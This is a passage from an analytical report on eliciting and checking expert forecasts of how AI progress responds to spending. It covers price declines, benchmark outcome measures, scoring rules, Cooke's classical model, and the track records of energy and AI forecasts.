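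Better algorithms explain only part of the fall in prices, because companies also cut prices to compete and chips get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* accounts for competition by using open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can run, so their prices should stay close to costs. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both the science and mathematics benchmarks. Hardware gets about 30 percent cheaper each year, and adjusting for that leaves a roughly threefold annual fall attributed to algorithms.

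That threefold figure depends on which models the analysis includes. Across all the open-weight models with science scores, not only the best-value ones, the yearly fall is 1.2-fold, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.4. The hardware adjustment turns that into a slight rise. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues plausibly suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. Still, an elicitation would have to specify whether experts should forecast the cheapest model available or a typical one.

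How fast the price falls also depends on the level of the score. On the science benchmark, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. So the rate of cost decline for AI, like the elasticity of a benchmark score, is not a single number.

Meanwhile, running the top-scoring model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Newer models were often larger and generated longer reasoning. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task testing one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI. The cost of a fixed level of performance fell sharply while the cost of the best available performance rose, so a cost outcome and a capability outcome can move in opposite directions over the same period.

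*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds quality-adjusted price indexes for AI services, doesn't find a clear rise or fall in the price per completed task. It calculates this price by multiplying a model's posted price by the amount of text the model generates on a fixed set of tests, and it uses a regression to adjust for quality. From April 2025 the pooled index rises by 0.31 a year, with an interval from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. The interval excludes a fivefold yearly fall, whether the figures are proportions or logarithms.

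The disagreement probably comes largely from coverage. The per-task index includes only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier tracked by related research, and prices would be expected to fall fastest for models on that frontier. *The Price of Progress* also found slower declines, of 1.2-fold a year in science and 2.7-fold in mathematics, when it counted all open-weight models rather than only the best-value ones. The two study periods also overlap by only eight months. Two thirds of the per-task observations in *The Price of Intelligence* combine an earlier month's price with a measurement of text use from July 2026 or later, which adds more doubt. *The Price of Progress* has the better evidence on the cheapest model that reaches a given score, but neither study supports a confident statement about what a typical customer pays per task.

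These prices also can't be used in the worked example, because they measure the cost of running a model and the ECI slope concerns training. A lower running cost raises the score only if the user spends the savings on more computation. *The Price of Progress* finds that a tenfold increase in the price per run is associated with a rise of about 0.57 in the log-odds of success on the science benchmark. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but its results are consistent with each other only if the base is 10. At that rate, a model that is 1.26 times cheaper to run would go from 50 percent to about 51.4 percent for the same money, instead of the 57.4 percent in the example. The benchmarks differ and the 0.57 is only a correlation, but the gap is large enough that an interviewer should always say which cost the experts are estimating.

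### What to ask experts for

An interviewer could avoid the conversion by asking for the score itself at each budget. But the resulting elasticity would be valid only for that benchmark and starting score, so a ministry that wants to use the answers more widely needs a quantity whose elasticity depends less on either. The table shows how four candidates would change in the worked example, again with training compute fixed.

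| Outcome | Change with ten times the budget | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.26 times as high | Closest to an energy cost | Depends on scale and says little about new abilities |
| ECI | 1.5 points higher | Continues when evaluators replace benchmarks | Has an arbitrary zero |
| Log-odds of success | 0.30 higher | Same gain from any starting score | Slope differs between benchmarks |
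| Time horizon | 1.11 times as long | Has a familiar unit, hours | Few long tasks have measured human times |

Questions about algorithmic efficiency are best suited to people who develop training methods. Each question should name a model to match, the tests that define a match, and the scale at which developers apply the new algorithms. "How many operations will it take to match GPT-5 on these ten benchmarks at the end of 2029?" is much better than "How much more efficient will algorithms be?" Laboratories rarely publish how much compute went into their models, so it would be hard to check which forecasts were right.

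The ECI is better for comparing budgets over several years, because no single benchmark is likely to remain useful for that long. Experts should forecast a difference in points rather than a percentage change, since the percentage depends on the index's arbitrary zero point. They also need to know which version of the index their forecasts refer to, because Epoch AI adds benchmarks and re-estimates the scores.

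Because few people think in log-odds, the interviewer can ask experts for ordinary scores, and the analyst can convert them to log-odds afterwards. The conversion removes the effect of the starting score, which accounts for most of the tenfold spread in the first table. It works badly near 0 or 100 percent, where solving one more or one fewer task changes the log-odds a great deal.

The time horizon comes closest to combining the strengths of a cost and a capability outcome. It measures what a system can do, and it has a meaningful zero and no ceiling, so an elasticity makes sense. The figure of 1.11 in the table uses Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that one percent more training compute lengthens the horizon by 0.454 percent. Calculating the figure from the ECI instead, with five points for each doubling of the horizon, gives 1.23, a gain about twice as large.

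Long tasks are the problem, because an expert could forecast a horizon of several weeks but nobody can yet measure one well. Tadepalli notes that METR's January 2026 set contains 31 tasks that should take a person at least eight hours, and that only five of them have times from people who completed them. METR also says its tasks differ from real work because they are scored automatically and have a clearly defined scope.

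For a ministry, it is probably most useful to ask each expert to estimate both algorithmic efficiency and the score on a named benchmark at each budget. The score answers the ministry's question, and the efficiency estimate draws on what technical experts know best. Comparing the two also tests the conversion from efficiency to scores. If an expert's efficiency estimates imply a gain of 1.5 ECI points but their score estimates imply 10, the interviewer can ask whether the expert is counting extra training compute or expects research to produce abilities that more efficient training alone would not.

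## How forecasts that depend on spending can be checked

An expert might forecast a laboratory's best score on a benchmark at the end of 2029 for three research budgets: 50 percent with $5 billion a year, 60 percent with $10 billion and 68 percent with $20 billion. A colleague might forecast 59, 60 and 61 percent for the same budgets. Between the two smaller budgets, the first expert's elasticity of score with respect to spending is ln(60/50) / ln 2, or 0.26, and the colleague's is 0.02, so their estimates of the effect of spending differ more than tenfold. If the laboratory spends $10 billion a year and scores 60 percent, both experts' forecasts for that budget are correct, and the outcome doesn't show who is right about the effect of spending.

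Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked their panel to rate questions for research on AI forecasting. The panel rated how best to validate forecasts as the most important question, at 4.62 out of 5, though only eight people rated it. The paper's text also calls it the most feasible question, but that seems optimistic, and several others have higher feasibility ratings in the paper's table.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models did most of the drafting, which the researchers directed and checked. The researchers point out that nobody has a track record of forecasting artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, because it hasn't arrived. Benchmark forecasts are easier to check because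 they resolve within a few years. But Sarma and colleagues warn that someone well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones.

### Scoring the budget that occurred

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An expert who gives a 70 percent chance that the laboratory will pass some threshold gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent earns 0.25. If an expert makes ten forecasts of 70 percent and seven of the events happen, the average score is 0.21. If only five happen, the average is 0.29, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time.

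Experts can't improve their expected Brier score by misstating their beliefs. If an expert believes the probability is p but states q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

The simplest check on ranges is coverage, or how often they contain the outcome. The range between an expert's 10th and 90th percentiles should contain it 80 percent of the time, so we expect two misses in ten forecasts. A well-calibrated expert has only a 3 percent chance of five or more misses. But an expert whose ranges contain just 60 percent of outcomes has a 63 percent chance of fewer than five, so ten forecasts are too few to catch most experts this overconfident. With fifty forecasts, flagging anyone with more than 15 misses would catch about 90 percent of them.

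Coverage also ignores how wide the ranges are. An expert could pass by giving 0 to 100 percent on eight questions and very narrow ranges on the other two. The *interval score* prevents this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are again better. For an 80 percent range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the outcome and the nearer end. A range of 55 to 70 scores 15 if the outcome is 62, but 15 + 10 × 4 = 55 if the outcome is 74. A wider range of 40 to 85 scores 45 in both cases.

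The actual budget will rarely match one of the three the experts considered exactly. If the laboratory spends $13 billion, the analyst can interpolate between the forecasts for $10 billion and $20 billion on a logarithmic scale, which gives 63.0 for the first expert and 60.4 for the colleague. The analyst should choose that method before anyone knows the outcome. The two forecasts now differ, but a score of 63 would be weak evidence for the larger elasticity, because the colleague may have started from too low a level.

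These scores suit forecasts that assume the expert *learns* of a budget. They unfairly penalize forecasts that assume the money is a lottery gift, because real budgets tend to be larger after good results, so a correct forecast for the gift will look too low. Forecasts can also affect the budget. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding, so experts who expect high returns to spending may help bring about the large budget, and their forecasts for the small one then go untested.

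### Questions with known answers

A ministry that has to choose a budget now can't wait until 2029, but it can test the experts on questions to which it already has the answers. Roger Cooke and two co-authors proposed a method for this in 1988 that became known as the *classical model*. As Colson and Cooke describe it in *Expert Elicitation* (2018), each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities the ministry cares about and for a set of *calibration questions* from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

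If a well-calibrated expert gives 90 percent ranges for ten calibration questions, about one of the true values should fall outside its range. The chance of three or more misses is 7 percent, of four or more 1 percent, and of five or more 0.2 percent.

The full calibration score also takes account of where the true values fall. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values. If pₖ is the expected share for bin k, sₖ is the actual share and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

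T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a T at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. If the bins contain 2, 8, 9 and 1 of 20 true values, T is 0.89 and the calibration score is 0.83. If they contain 3, 7, 6 and 4, T is 9.3 and the score is 0.026.

The *information score* measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a flat distribution over the plausible range. If the expert gives probability pₖ to bin k, which covers a share rₖ of that range, the score for one question is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ). On a benchmark with a plausible range from 0 to 100, an expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 40, 60 and 80 scores 0.56, while one whose percentiles are 55, 62 and 70 scores 1.4.

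An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If the well-calibrated expert typically gives wider ranges than the poorly calibrated one, the first has a product of 0.83 × 0.56 = 0.46 and gets 93 percent of the weight, while the second has 0.026 × 1.4 = 0.036 and gets 7 percent. The analyst also sets a minimum calibration score, and experts below it get no weight. Colson and Cooke explain that information scores in a study typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore can't make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

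Colson and Cooke examined 33 applications of the classical model made between 2006 and March 2015. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason not to rely on credentials. Weighting experts by performance gave more accurate and more informative combined forecasts than weighting them equally.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier tests of the classical model judged each combination of expert judgments using the same questions and the same product of scores that had set the weights. This favours the classical model. A fairer test would set the weights on some calibration questions and compare the combinations on others.

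A more serious problem for AI is that the calibration score assumes the answers to calibration questions are independent, but they often have a common cause. If developers unexpectedly find a better way to train reasoning models, scores on many benchmarks will exceed the forecasts at once, and an expert may look badly calibrated because of one surprise. Calleo (2026) simulated such cases in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. A test that should have rejected 5 percent of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent.

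Calleo corrects for this by estimating how many independent questions the set is worth. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in Calleo's model, even a very large set is worth no more than about 15 independent questions. Correlation also affects the coverage test, so fifty benchmark forecasts for one year may provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones would.

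Good calibration questions for distant technologies are also hard to find, as Verdolini and colleagues acknowledge. Colson and Cooke rule out general-knowledge questions because performance on them may have little to do with expertise. But AI experts already know last year's important benchmark results, and next month's results test only short-range forecasting. The ministry wants to know who can judge the effect of an unprecedented budget several years ahead, but any question whose answer is already available covers a smaller budget or a shorter period.

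Unpublished experiments might be the best source of data for checking these forecasts. A laboratory could tell the analyst in confidence how much a model's score rose when it trained the model with ten times the compute, and outside experts could estimate the increase. This would at least test how well they judge the effect of compute on a score, rather than the score itself, although it would cover only one of the steps between a budget and a score.

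### Comparing surveys

We should trust an expert's answer less if it depends on how the interviewer asked the question. Energy research has enough surveys to test for this. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, collected 19 surveys of 215 experts on the costs of five technologies in 2030, and analysed 16 of the surveys. They measured each expert's uncertainty as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, divided by the median, then estimated how it varied with the survey and the expert.

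| Comparison | Difference in relative width of range |
|---|---|
| In person rather than by post or online | 33% wider |
| Academic rather than industry experts | 12% wider |
| European rather than American experts | 12% narrower |
| Carbon capture rather than solar power | 63% wider |
| High rather than low research budget | No significant difference |

Since experts tend to be overconfident, the wider ranges from interviews are probably an improvement. A good interviewer can push people to consider extreme outcomes. Nemet and colleagues note that the ranges could also be wider because people who agree to an interview were already more open to different outcomes. Experts weren't randomly assigned to interviews, so the data can't separate these explanations.

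Interviews widened the ranges mostly by making the best case more optimistic. An interview changed the logarithm of the best-case cost 2.7 times as much as moving from a low to a high research budget did for solar power, 2.1 times as much for nuclear power and 3.5 times as much for biofuels. An analyst who compared an interview about a large budget with an online survey about a small one could easily attribute the interview's effect to the larger budget.

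*The Effects of Expert Selection, Elicitation Design, and R&D Assumptions* (Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues, 2015) covers five solar surveys with 65 experts. Again, experts who were interviewed gave more optimistic cost estimates. Unlike in the nuclear study, neither nationality nor type of employer affected the central estimates. Larger research budgets increased uncertainty, mainly because they improved the best outcomes more than the worst. In some versions of the analysis, European experts gave wider ranges than Americans, the opposite of the pooled result in the table. That pooled result came mostly from biofuels, so this evidence is a poor basis for correcting AI experts' answers for nationality.

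Surveys can agree and still be wrong, because the experts may share a mistake. These comparisons also don't show whether the type of survey changes the *elasticity*. It would change if interviews lowered experts' cost forecasts by a larger percentage at large budgets than at small ones, but Nemet and colleagues estimate a single effect of interviews across all budgets. An AI study could test this by randomly assigning experts to an interview or an online form and comparing the two groups' elasticities.

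### Checking that the answers fit together

Some mistakes are visible before anyone knows an outcome. An expert gives a 70 percent chance of passing a benchmark threshold with a high budget and 40 percent with a low one, and thinks the two budgets are equally likely. Her overall probability must then be

0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 percent

If she says 65, her answers contradict each other, because an overall forecast of 65 would require the chance of the high budget to be (65 − 40) / (70 − 40), or 83 percent. The interviewer can ask which of the four numbers she wants to change. It's best to ask for the overall forecast first and return to it after other questions, since experts who see all four together may just calculate it from the other three.

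The interviewer can also reverse a question. If an expert says that doubling a $10 billion budget would raise the score from 60 to 66, the expert should answer $20 billion when asked what budget a score of 66 would need. An expert who answers $50 billion has implied two different elasticities of score with respect to budget, 0.14 and 0.06.

Unlike accuracy scores, these checks apply to every budget, including those that never occur, but they can only reveal contradictions. An expert who gives 90 and 20 percent, with 55 overall, is as coherent as the one who gives 70 and 40, even though the first expects more than twice the gain. The averaging rule holds strictly only when the expert learns the budget. If a lottery sets it, the average can differ from the overall forecast, for example when extra money achieves more in laboratories whose research is already going well.

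### Testing models on past data

To learn how progress responds to spending, forecasters who test a model on held-back results should give it the actual budgets or compute for those years. Otherwise the model may fail because it predicted the wrong budget, or succeed because two errors cancelled out.

Even a model that passes may have the wrong elasticity. Consider two models of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with different slopes against the logarithm of training compute:

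- Model A has a slope of 6.5 and no separate trend.
- Model B has a slope of 4.0 and adds 3.8 points a year for better algorithms.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, both models predict a rise of 9.8 points a year, so held-out data with the same growth can't separate them, however much there is. But the models disagree about what happens if a laboratory doubles its compute and changes nothing else: model A predicts a gain of 4.5 points and model B only 2.8. Data from a period when compute grew at a different rate can help separate them. For a year in which compute only doubled, model A would predict a rise of 4.5 points and model B a rise of 6.6. Forecasters should therefore hold out the periods in which inputs sped up or slowed down, even if these aren't the most recent.

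Forecasters can run a model fitted to past data at the budgets the experts considered, then compare its elasticity with theirs. If the model gives 0.3 and the experts give 0.1, the interviewer can ask what the experts expect to change. They may foresee a chip shortage that isn't in that data, or they may have underestimated how much the budget would buy. Agreement between the model and the experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because many experts know the trends the model is fitted to and may have based their answers on them.

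According to Sarma and colleagues, a single team or person typically produces each influential forecasting model, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or vary the assumptions. They recommend that institutions independent of the organisations whose progress is being forecast regularly compare the models' predictions with outcomes.

### Accidents and lotteries

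A fire or court order that cut one laboratory's compute but not its rival's would also let the analyst check the experts. They would forecast the effect as soon as the cut happened, and the analyst would later compare the changes at the two laboratories:

effect = (change at the affected laboratory) − (change at the other laboratory)

If the affected laboratory has 30 percent less compute for a year and gains 10 ECI points while its rival gains 12, the effect is −2 points. Dividing by ln 0.7 gives a slope of 5.6, which the analyst can compare with the experts' forecasts.

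At a slope of 6.5, a 30 percent cut in compute lowers the index by only 2.3 points. That would be too small to distinguish from measurement error, since Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for one model, Claude Fable 5, is 7 points wide. A 90 percent cut lowers the index by 15 points, so a single accident would need to be severe to give a clear result, and that result might not hold for increases in compute. The rival's results are also an imperfect guide to what would have happened without the accident, because the rival may buy the chips that the affected laboratory couldn't use.

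If 200 qualified university teams applied for computing grants and a ministry could afford only 100, it could create a better test by choosing the winners by lottery. Experts would forecast the average result for each group, and both forecasts could be checked. Because random selection makes the groups alike on average, the difference between their results would measure the effect of the grants. The test would show which experts are good at judging the effect of money, though not what another $10 billion would do at a frontier laboratory.

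### A design for an AI elicitation

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask how AI progress would change under different levels of investment, because a government can't tell from a single probability what its decision would achieve. A study that did this and used all the checks might involve 30 experts, ten laboratories and three budgets for each laboratory: half its planned spending, the planned amount and double that amount.

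1. Each expert answers 20 calibration questions on subjects with few common causes, such as chip prices, hiring, unpublished training experiments and benchmarks of unrelated skills. The analyst uses half to set weights and the other half to check whether the weights improve the combined forecast.
2. The analyst draws lots to decide which experts have an interview and which use an online form.
3. Each expert forecasts benchmark scores at the end of 2027 and 2029 for three of the laboratories, with a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile at each budget. Experts also state how likely each budget is and give an overall forecast. They then resolve any contradictions.
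4. Modellers make forecasts for the same budgets, after testing their models on periods when the growth of compute changed.
5. The analyst publishes the questions, forecasts, code and scoring rules before any outcome is known.
6. Experts also forecast the results of a grant lottery and update their forecasts if an accident changes a laboratory's resources.

Forecasting several laboratories helps check the forecasts for budgets that a single laboratory would leave unobserved, because the laboratories' budgets will differ. Suppose the experts' average forecasts are 50 for laboratories that spend half the planned amount, 60 for those that spend the planned amount and 68 for those that spend twice the planned amount. The expected gap between the lowest and highest spenders is then 18 points. If those two groups were similar beforehand but average 54 and 64, the observed gap is only 10 points.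 The observed elasticity is ln(64/54) / ln 4, or 0.12, compared with a forecast of 0.22.

The laboratories didn't get their budgets at random, so this comparison isn't proof. The true effect of spending is probably even smaller than the observed gap if successful laboratories attracted more money, or larger if lagging laboratories spent more to catch up. The analyst should record why each budget changed, and check whether the experts who overestimated the effect of spending at these laboratories also overestimated the effect of the grants.

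## How past forecasts turned out

A study of that kind wouldn't have its last results until 2030. Older forecasts can already be checked, though few include a budget. Energy researchers have compared cost forecasts with actual costs. Since 2021, several groups have used contests and surveys to forecast AI benchmark scores and the inputs to AI research.

### Energy costs in 2019

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both kinds of forecast against what technologies actually cost in 2019. Two of its four authors, Anadon and Verdolini, had run energy elicitations themselves and had no obvious reason to want elicitations to do badly.

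One set of forecasts came from expert elicitations, and the other came from four statistical models that used only past costs and production. Some of the models follow Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The others follow a general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from the EU's research news service, lists the only six technologies that had both elicited forecasts and observed costs: nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead.

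The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Similarly, *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier reviews found outcomes too often fell outside the ranges that experts gave.

But both methods were too pessimistic. Their median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is a change across the energy sector, driven by new policies and by social and market forces. Neither the experts' forecasts nor those from a curve fitted to earlier years accounted for it.

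In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the Italian climate research centre where Verdolini works, the researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts. They compared only six technologies, and some of the experts' ranges contained the outcome. The six results are also not independent, because subsidies for clean power can make wind and solar cheaper at the same time. Calleo found the same problem with calibration questions. The six technologies may therefore amount to only two or three separate tests.

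A larger panel doesn't seem to make forecasts much more accurate. The largest study in Verdolini and colleagues' review surveyed 163 experts on wind power in 2015, and over the next five years costs fell far faster than the experts had predicted. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) describes a later survey of 140 experts. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that the new cost forecasts for 2050 were about 50 percent lower than the old ones.

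It may help more to ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising. The analyst then uses those ratings to look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. For onshore wind, solar panels and solar thermal plants, the resulting ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. The researchers knew those costs when they tested the method, so forecasting something still unknown would be a harder test.

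### Two readings of the fall in solar prices

Most of the solar elicitations took place before 2010, when prices began to fall rapidly. The experts had expected costs to decline at about their long-run historical rate. Verdolini and colleagues (2018) offer two interpretations. The experts may have missed a lasting change in the trend, or they may have been right about the long run and the fall between 2010 and 2014 was a random deviation that later years would offset.

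Later evidence suggests that the fall in prices was a lasting change. If it had been a deviation, prices should have drifted back towards the old trend, but the 2019 comparison, which included solar modules, found costs below the forecasts almost everywhere. *Clean technology cost projections*, a later compilation of data for energy modellers, notes that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries. The experts' forecasts were usually for 2030, so they could still prove right, but many of them would require costs to stop falling.

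Forecasters who learn from this to expect faster change could overcorrect. Nuclear costs rose in the past, and the nuclear experts were more hopeful than that history suggested. Meng and colleagues' models also don't forecast faster progress than the experts did for every technology. Their 2030 cost forecasts are lower than the experts' for modular technologies, such as those mass-produced in identical units, and higher for less modular ones.

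### Forecasts of AI's inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biosecurity, climate change or existential risk in general. They worked in teams, exchanged arguments in writing and revised their forecasts over four stages. For many questions, they forecast five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

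Some of the questions concerned the inputs to AI. Hadshar, who analysed the answers with the institute, compared them with the inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023. Epoch AI had based its inputs on historical trends.

| Input | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
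| Yearly growth in that cost | 34 to 91% | 6 to 11% | 6 to 20% |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |

(Epoch AI's ranges are 80 percent intervals, and the others run from the median 5th percentile to the median 95th. Hadshar's post has a second table that gives Epoch AI's range for algorithms as 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, which is 2.2- to 5.6-fold.)

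The ranges for spending don't overlap. Over ten years, spending would grow 2.8-fold at 11 percent a year and 19-fold at 34 percent.

The forecasts of the cost of the largest training run soon turned out to be too low. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, but by Epoch AI's estimate a run in 2023 had already cost more. The experts' median only matched the estimated cost of that run, which took place more than a year before the forecast date. The teams had given sensible reasons for caution. Training costs seemed stuck at around $10 million for several years, technology companies were cutting budgets, and recent research suggested that developers would run short of text before they could use much larger models well. In 2022, one team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a model DeepMind had released earlier that year.

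Forecasts of the price of computing were also too pessimistic. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that by 2023 a dollar bought an amount of computation outside the superforecasters' 90 percent range for 2024. Some participants used old data and unknowingly predicted a future price higher than the current one. An interviewer could have prevented that error by giving everyone the latest price, as Harvard's background material did for energy costs.

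The forecasts on algorithms are harder to judge because they covered only the reduction in computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, whereas Epoch AI's figure also covers language models. Efficiency on the AlexNet task had improved 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Extrapolating that rate would have given a forecast at the top of the experts' range and near the bottom of Epoch AI's, so some of the gap comes from the choice of task rather than from pessimism. Participants also noticed that nobody was submitting new results to the task's public leaderboard, which suggested that researchers had lost interest in the task.

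### What the inputs would achieve

To see how much the tournament's forecasts mattered, Hadshar put them into the Direct Approach, a model that estimates when developers will have enough effective compute for transformative AI. Transformative AI is defined here by yearly world output exceeding its previous record by 15 percent.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
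|---|---|---|---|
| Median year of arrival | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |

Growth in spending affected these results most, closely followed by growth in algorithmic efficiency. A similar exercise with an older model, built by Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy in 2020, moved the median from 2050 to about 2090. Spending was again the largest single cause. Cotra assumed that the cost of the largest training run would double every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters' median forecasts implied a doubling every 8.4 years.

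Tournament participants also directly estimated the probability of transformative AI by 2070. The median was 3.75 percent among superforecasters and 16 percent among experts, far below what the model produced from their own inputs. Epoch AI's 76 percent is about 72 points above the superforecasters' median. Replacing the inputs accounts for 23 of those points, and disagreement with the rest of the model accounts for the other 49. For the experts, the gap is 60 points, with 11 due to the inputs and 49 to disagreement with the rest of the model.

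This division is useful, although the exact split depends on which inputs Hadshar replaced. The participants disagreed somewhat with Epoch AI about how fast spending and algorithms would grow, and much more about what would follow. Part of the remaining disagreement is about economics, since superforecasters gave a 13 percent chance by 2070 to AI that could fully substitute for human labour, over three times the chance they gave to 15 percent growth. But 13 percent is far below 53 percent, so most of them also doubted that the compute the model requires would be enough.

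Their long-range answers weren't entirely consistent either. In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance that growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2100, but a 3.75 percent chance that it would do so before 2070. The experts gave 10 percent for 2100 and 16 percent for 2070. A later deadline can't make an event less likely, so if the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves to produce these medians. Small differences between such forecasts therefore mean very little.

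### Benchmark scores

Forecasters also underestimated capability, which can happen when they underestimate inputs. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach 12.7 percent by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Sarma and colleagues write that the actual results lay in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

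Steinhardt repeated the exercise for 2023 and added his own forecasts. The best MATH score, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so his median was slightly too high. The best MMLU score, 86.4 percent, was at his 66th percentile. Both forecasts were about as good as could be expected, and they show that a forecaster can avoid underestimating AI progress after a year of poor forecasts.

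By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. Forecasters in Steinhardt's first contest had also underestimated progress.

The low forecasts of training costs could account for a large part of this miss. At the slope of 6.5 used earlier, a forecaster who underestimates training compute by half will forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index 4.5 points too low. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, that turns a true score of 71 percent into a forecast of 50 percent. But participants forecast spending and scores in separate questions, and nobody asked them what score they would expect if spending turned out to be twice as high. Somebody with the individual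 answers could at least check whether participants who forecast more spending also forecast higher scores.

### A monthly panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. The panel has more than 300 experts (including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Members explain their answers in writing, and most questions are about things outsiders can check.

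In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon scored 33 percent, reaching the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

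The miss is less striking than it sounds, because the hard section had only 15 problems. One reader of the institute's article pointed out that the four leading models had each solved one problem when the survey opened, covering three different problems in total. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about 5 percent of the time, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The problems also change each quarter and the forecast was for the best result, which makes a high score more likely. The experts should have allowed for that, but it makes this question weaker evidence that they misjudged AI's programming ability.

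Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Because the record can only rise, the public's median is already too low. The new figure was less than half an hour below the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

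These forecasts seem to have gone wrong because the panel extrapolated an older trend. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December takes 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which was the average pace from 2019 to 2025. METR's more recent data suggest that the horizon doubles every four months, and at that pace it would reach about 6.4 hours by the same date.

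Respondents to the same survey also forecast when AI would first complete eight-hour tasks at that success rate. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Combined with their forecast for 2026, the experts' answer implies that the horizon will double only about once every two and a half to three years from 2027. The experts may expect a sharp slowdown. The question's format probably doesn't explain the slow pace, because Grace and colleagues found that people give earlier dates when asked for a year than when asked for probabilities for fixed years.

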